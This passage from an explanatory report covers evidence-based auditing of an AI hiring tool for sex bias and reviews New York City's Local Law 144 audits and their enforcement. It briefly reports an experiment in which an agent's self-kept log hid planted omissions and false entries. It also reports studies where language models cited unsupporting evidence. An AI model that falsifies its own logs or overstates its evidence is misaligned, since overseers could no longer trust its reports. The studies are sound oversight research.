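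By this method, the employer's claim would become: "From January to June, we compared men's and women's selection rates every month for the version in use, as plan M-1 required, and responded to every alert." A month without a test or an alert without a response would contradict it. To support it, the employer needs evidence for all five of these sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Argument | Records |
|---|---|---|
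| The employer set its rules before January | The outside auditor received the plan's hash in December | M-1 |
| It tested complete data every month | There are six results, and their totals match the careers website's | T-1 to T-6 |
| Each test covered the version in use | The version in each decision matches the release register | D-1 to D-6000, C-3 |
| It responded to every alert | Each alert leads to a decision with reasons | A-1 to A-5, C-4 |
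| Nobody altered the records later | The hashes match the outside auditor's copies | Integrity check |

The second argument relies on the careers website's totals rather than the tool's own log. Zhao cites an experiment that supports this choice. Researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log exposed none of them, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28.

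The third sub-claim has the weakest support because the decision records and the release register both rely on what the provider told the employer. If the provider had changed the model in February without changing the version number, the records and register would still match. February's comparison of men and women would remain valid, but the employer would be wrong about which model it applied to. The employer should therefore list "the provider renumbers the tool whenever it changes the model" as an assumption. Running the same invented applications through the tool every day would help to test it.

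### Two tests of the package

Before the audit, the employer can ask someone who had no part in the work, such as an internal auditor from another department, to try two traces.

In the first test, the stranger picks one rejected applicant. They should choose from the careers website's list, not from the tool's log. Suppose they choose the woman whom version 2 rejected on 10 June. They first trace the decision back to its origins:

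1. Her application number leads to decision D-5312, with a score of 61 against a threshold of 65.
2. The hash in that record matches the application file, so this is the file the tool read.
3. The version number leads to the release (C-3), its approval (C-1) and the waiver (C-2).

Then they trace it forward:

1. Recruiter R7 read the application at 15:10 and agreed with the rejection.
2. June's result (T-6) counts her among the 340 women rejected that month.
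3. The decision to withdraw version 2 (A-5) puts her on the list for rescreening by version 1, which should lead to a new result or a date for one.

Software can do much of the first half. Nakrani describes a function that lists all the evidence behind a given conclusion in reading order, one line per event, with the result of the hash check. For the second half, somebody has to search for later records that refer to D-5312.

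In the second test, the stranger picks one alert and follows it to its outcome. The April alert leads to the permission of 6 May, then the replay, then the withdrawal. As of mid-July, the trail ends with three checks on version 1 that the employer has not yet made, the first due by 5 August. An unfinished case is acceptable if it has an owner and a date. If the stranger repeats the test in November and finds no checks, the employer has not confirmed that its remedy worked.

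The point at which a trace fails helps to identify the fault:

| Where the trace stops | What it may reveal |
|---|---|
| An application has no decision record | The tool never processed it, or the log lost it; the applicant may still be waiting |
| The application file doesn't match its hash | Somebody changed or replaced the file after the decision |
| A version has no approval | Somebody released it without permission, or the approval is in an email |
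| A rejected woman is missing from the month's data | The selection rate is wrong, and other people may be missing too |
| An alert has no later record | Nobody acted, or somebody acted and didn't record it |

The last row requires care, because a missing record doesn't prove that nothing happened. Zhao recommends reporting a lost log as a failure of record-keeping, separately from any verdict on the conduct. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) proposes a minimum bundle of evidence for every consequential action by an AI agent. If an organisation can't produce the bundle for a risky action, its claims to control the system are probably too vague, hard to verify or incomplete.

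If an auditor can't trace one decision, that is enough reason to search more widely. A successful trace is weak evidence about the other 5,999 decisions, and it doesn't show whether the traced decision was fair. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) separates whether an organisation can reconstruct a decision from whether the decision was right.

### Selective accounts, early conclusions and changing dashboards

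An account can mislead even if every statement in it is true. The example employer could report a ratio of 0.95 for January to March and 0.85 for the half-year, cite a genuine record for each, and leave out the 0.75. To prevent this, the employer should number its records in sequence, list all of them in the index and require the account to mention every alert. Someone other than the writer should then pick a few records that the account doesn't cite and ask why it left them out.

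If a manager asks for "a report showing that the tool is fair", the writer knows the conclusion before looking at the evidence. To guard against this, the writer should write down the claim and the decision rule first, as Zhao suggests, and allow "contradicted" and "undecidable" as verdicts. The employer can also remove a record, such as May's result, and check whether the writer would still reach the same conclusion. If so, the conclusion probably doesn't depend on the evidence. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) similarly degrades evidence in a controlled way to measure overclaiming.

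Dashboards that recalculate old figures are a third danger. The account should cite the saved monthly result instead, and any chart should include the date of its data.

### Summaries drafted by a language model

A language model can turn hundreds of records into readable prose in minutes, but it may cite the wrong record for a statement. *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on a task close to the employer's. Each model had to write a report from a closed set of evidence from a phone and cite that evidence. All three reports contained all 27 expected facts, but only 89% of the required citations were valid in one report, 77% in another and none in the third. With a second phone, whose evidence supported no reportable findings, the models still produced 38 unsupported claims. The study covers only six reports,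 and at least two of the models were small or lightweight, so the percentages may not apply to stronger models.

Stronger models make subtler mistakes, such as backing a claim with a genuine quotation that only partly supports it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models to answer medical questions and support each claim with an exact quotation from clinical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 supplied genuine quotations for 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37% of the claims and partly supported most of the rest. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85%, so the evidence often existed and the model had quoted too little of it. The best models in the study fully supported 72% to 78% of their claims.

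A similar draft for the employer might read, "Version 2 advanced 15% of women, so the employer withdrew it (T-4)." T-4 contains the 15% figure but nothing about the withdrawal. Software that checks only whether the record number exists would accept the sentence.

Giving the model more material may make its citations less reliable. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested models that search the web and write reports with citations. When they raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of cited facts that the sources supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Repeated summarising also introduces errors. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced mistakes through systems in which several AI agents pass notes to one another. In one system, 4% of the excerpts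 taken directly from documents had errors, compared with 71% of the sampled sentences in notes that another agent wrote from the search results. Using the original excerpts instead of those notes, and telling the main agent to avoid uncited information, made the citations more reliable.

Newer models may do better, but a wrong record number looks just like a right one, so the employer still has to check every citation. It could work as follows:

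1. Give the model the original records for one part of the account at a time, without earlier summaries.
2. Require a record number and an exact quotation for every statement.
3. Use ordinary software to check that each record exists and contains the quotation.
4. Have a person compare each statement with its record and mark it as supported, overstated, contradicted or unsupported.
5. Check the draft against the index for missing alerts and gaps.
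6. Save the draft, the model's version and the corrections.

The fourth step takes the most time. At two minutes each, checking 100 statements would take more than three hours. The checker will also make mistakes. In the study by Das and colleagues, the first and second assessments agreed on 494 of 612 claims, or 81%. A second person should therefore check the statements that matter most, such as those about alerts and the reasons for decisions.

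### What the regulator, the auditor and the public receive

The employer should write one account and adapt its level of detail to each reader:

| | Regulator | Auditor | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written account | Full, with answers to specific questions | Full, with the assurance case | One or two pages in plain language |
| Results | Counts by month and version | The same, plus the data to recalculate them | Counts by version, with very small groups merged |
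| Individual decisions | Those the law entitles it to request | Any the auditor picks, under pseudonyms | None |
| Alerts | Every alert and response | The same, with all the supporting records | What crossed the limit, when, and what the employer changed |
| Known gaps | All | All | All that could change the conclusion |

The ICO's guidance takes the same approach. People affected by a decision can receive a summary, backed by a more detailed version for experts and auditors. Sensitive evidence stays in a repository that only a limited group can open.

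Galdon Clavell argues in *Checklist for AI Auditing* that every audit should result in a public document. An internal report would record the problems and the measures to reduce them. The public report would describe the system, the method and the improvements, and propose how often to repeat the audit and with which metrics. Later reports would refer readers back to the first one. Applicants could then see whether the employer had kept its promises, although a company that expects lawsuits may be reluctant to publish so much.

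An employer can leave out bad news when it shortens the account for the public, so it should keep a list of everything it removed, with the reason for each removal, and give that list to the auditor.

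## What New York's published bias audits show

Since July 2023, employers in New York City that use a covered hiring tool have had to publish a summary of a yearly bias audit under Local Law 144. Researchers have collected and studied these summaries. Readers can learn little from most of them about how an employer's own tool treats applicants, partly because of poor records and partly because of how the city wrote and enforced the law.

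### Employers that published nothing

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes a search of 391 employers' websites by 155 students in autumn 2023. The students looked for audits as a job applicant would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city at the time, 14 had an audit report.

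A missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may use no automated tool, or may have concluded that its tool falls outside the law. Or it may have hidden an unfavourable audit, never heard of the law, or posted the report where nobody can find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, where the public can't tell an employer with no duty to publish one from an employer that broke the law. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply, but can't calculate what share of covered employers don't.

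The problem arises because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies. Two employers can use the same tool, but only the one that gives its score more weight than any other factor needs an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

An employer with a bad result also has a reason not to publish it. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more than the fine, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in the audits. According to Wright and colleagues, several of the auditors interviewed had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit.

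The published results fit that account. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. One employer had withdrawn a report with low ratios before the students started searching. These findings are a good reason not to treat the published audits as typical, though they don't prove that employers hide bad ones.

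### What the 116 audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues did a longer search, spending hundreds of hours over 18 months from July 2023 looking through careers pages, privacy policies, auditors' websites and search engines. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 separate audits, because one report can cover several tools or jobs.

About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit. More than 98% of them use software to track applicants, according to an industry estimate. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the shortfall, because some of that software falls outside the law and some of the companies may not hire in New York, but 2% is still very low.

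Employers and auditors often posted a new report at the same web address as the old one, removing the earlier results from public view. Gerchick and colleagues saved permanent copies, but dropped one report from their data because it disappeared before they had preserved it properly. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

Many audits also lacked basic facts. In 86% of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date the employer first used the tool, which the law requires the employer to disclose. They couldn't identify the job in 62% or the auditor in 3.4%. Some tables contained selection rates that did not match the counts printed beside them.

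Three-quarters of the reports used historical data from real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the rules allow when there is too little historical data. The source was unclear in the remaining 9%. Some audits based on test data used scores from a random number generator, so the scores contained no information about how the tool treats anyone. In another case, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

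Historical data can mislead too, because auditors may pool the results of several employers that use the same tool. Suppose an auditor pools the example employer's figures for version 2 with those of nine other employers of the same size, where the tool advances 20% of men and 19% of women. The pooled rate for women is 18.6%, so the published impact ratio is 0.93. The example employer's own ratio is 0.75, but a reader of its website could not find this out.

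Gerchick and colleagues found that readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools provided by HireVue appeared to share some underlying results, with no explanation.

Another problem is that audits of scoring tools must compare groups at the median score, while employers set their own thresholds. Suppose that 250 of April's 500 men and 200 of the 400 women scored above the median. An auditor who treated the example tool as a scoring tool would report a ratio of 1. At the employer's threshold of 65, the tool advanced 100 men (20%) and 60 women (15%), a ratio of 0.75.

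### The four-fifths rule and missing applicants

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This result differs from the earlier study's nine low ratios partly because an audit lists many ratios and counts towards the 53% if even one is low. With so many groups, some of them small, a single low ratio may also be due to chance. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined.

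In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio exceeded 1, which should not happen under the rules. In most of these audits, the auditor had compared the groups with one that did not have the highest rate.

The larger uncertainty comes from applicants whose race or sex the employer didn't know. Such applicants appeared in 83% of the audits, and in several they far outnumbered the applicants with known details. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could go, using the bounds applied earlier to the example employer's 100 applicants of unstated sex:

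| Assumption about the missing applicants | Share of impact ratios that could be below 0.8 |
|---|---|
| All of them belong to the group in question | 70% |
| They have the same mix of groups as the known applicants | 28% |

Neither figure is an estimate of how many tools break the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the first assumption is unlikely to hold, and their reading of earlier research suggests the same of the second. But a published ratio above 0.8 is weak reassurance if the auditor left out a large share of applicants.

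Some companies claimed much more than this evidence could support. One provider wrote that its audit had ensured "any biases" did not influence its screening features, but the public version of the audit apparently did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' details were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

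### Auditors' access to data

Auditors depend on companies that may not want to help them. An employer usually leases its tool, so neither the employer nor its auditor can inspect the provider's model or training data directly. The auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed often had serious difficulty getting the data they thought they needed. They also worried that the law's loose wording would let bad actors choose favourable data and still comply. Groves and colleagues concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, conducted the research with the American institute Data & Society in late 2023, so the interviews describe the law's first months.

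Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules don't settle how auditors should access a tool, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. An auditor may leave out particular periods, provided the public report discloses this. The example employer could publish an audit of January to March, with a ratio of 0.95, and a reader would have to notice from the dates that it didn't cover version 2.

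Some auditors have asked for changes themselves. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software to carry out these audits. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), their paper, lists data requirements, the choice of groups, metrics and data reliability among the law's problems. Their company, Eticas.ai, sells audits, so it might benefit from broader requirements, but academic researchers raise many of the same points.

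### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller published an audit of how DCWP, the city agency responsible for the law, enforced it from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Timko and Schmidt work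 for DCI Consulting Group, which conducted the audits in a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found, so their employer has an interest in how strictly the city reviews such work.

Researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and the 32 companies came from those lists. The review therefore left out any employer that had not published an audit.

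Complaints were unlikely to fill that gap. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer it was about. Applicants may also not know they have grounds to complain. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, about the study by Wright and colleagues, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

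DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. This is a weak defence because most test complaints were misdirected. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints, train staff, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of tools in its investigations. It declined to research why so few people complain, to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller identified.

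### What the city changed in 2026

DCWP has gained a more active leader and more resources. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget and staff, a new Research and Analytics Division, and a commissioner, Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before DCWP contacts them. In October, the City Council held its first citywide hearing on AI. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in a speech the week before the hearing, Levine stressed enforcing existing laws.

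These changes could make enforcement stricter, but DCWP does not appear to have announced a case under Local Law 144 in 2026. In August, DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, explained how to report a missing audit, summary or notice but had no collection of published audits. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees and leaves the requirements for employers unchanged.

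### Which failures better records would fix

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws. The table matches each one to the failure it addresses and to the main source of that failure:

| Failure | Recommendation | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Audits are scattered across websites | A public archive run by the enforcement agency, and a standard web address | The law |
| New reports replace old ones | Keep every report available | Records |
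| Versions, dates and job details are missing | A standard, machine-readable format | Records |
| Nobody tests for bias by age, disability or pregnancy | Cover more groups | Scope |
| Auditors can't get the data they need | Wider access for auditors | The law; supplier contracts |
| Many applicants' race or sex is unknown | Report their results separately, and calculate bounds | Records, in part |
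| Pooled data and median scores hide an employer's own results | Explain the pooling, and measure at the thresholds employers use | Metric |
| Auditors declare that a tool has "passed" without a common standard | Published rules for reaching a conclusion | The law |
| Readers can't tell who acted on the results | Describe who reviewed the audit and how the company makes decisions about bias | Records |
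| Employers can publish nothing without consequence | Register an audit before using a tool, with clear penalties | Scope; enforcement |

An employer could fix the failures that come from records without waiting for a new law. The example employer could post each year's audit at a separate web address, report results for versions 1 and 2 separately, and add that 18 of the 100 April applicants who did not state their sex advanced. It could also publish its own counts next to any pooled figure.

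Records help less when an employer decides that the law doesn't apply to its tool. Even a rule requiring registration before use would miss tools that employers consider exempt. A city could require employers to register those tools too, with a dated explanation of how much weight recruiters give the score. An inspector could then compare the explanation with the decision records, and the public would no longer have to guess why an employer's careers page shows no audit.

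Even when an employer keeps good records, Local Law 144 doesn't require it to investigate or correct a bad result, however low the impact ratio. A different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's anti-discrimination law. Requiring employers to investigate low ratios and record the outcome would address the lack of follow-up more directly than requiring a longer audit report.

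Gerchick and colleagues warn that many of their ten proposals would be hard to put into practice because experts still disagree about how to audit algorithms. They also doubt that all ten together would be enough.

### The law as a first step

The law's defenders can fairly point out that it was the first of its kind in the country, passed when there was no broad national legislation, as the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it. Wright and colleagues, though critical, credit the law with creating a market for auditors and making more information about hiring tools public. Without the requirement to publish audits, nobody outside these companies could have discovered the random test scores or the missing applicants.

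That is a good argument for keeping and improving compulsory publication, but it doesn't show that the audits have helped applicants. Neither Wright and colleagues nor Gerchick and colleagues provide evidence that the audits reduced bias. Wright and colleagues say null compliance makes it impossible for researchers to know whether the law is reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor.

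The 13 pairs of reports from 2023 and 2024 don't settle the question either. Some of the later reports appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier ones. Where the data were new, a reader often couldn't tell whether the provider had changed the tool between audits. A higher ratio might reflect a fairer tool, different applicants or a different choice of data.

A convincing study would need selection rates before and after July 2023 for employers chosen regardless of whether they had published an audit. It would also need similar employers outside the city for comparison, since hiring tools were changing everywhere during those years. Published summaries don't contain these data, but employers could provide them if they had kept a record of each decision that included the version of the tool used.
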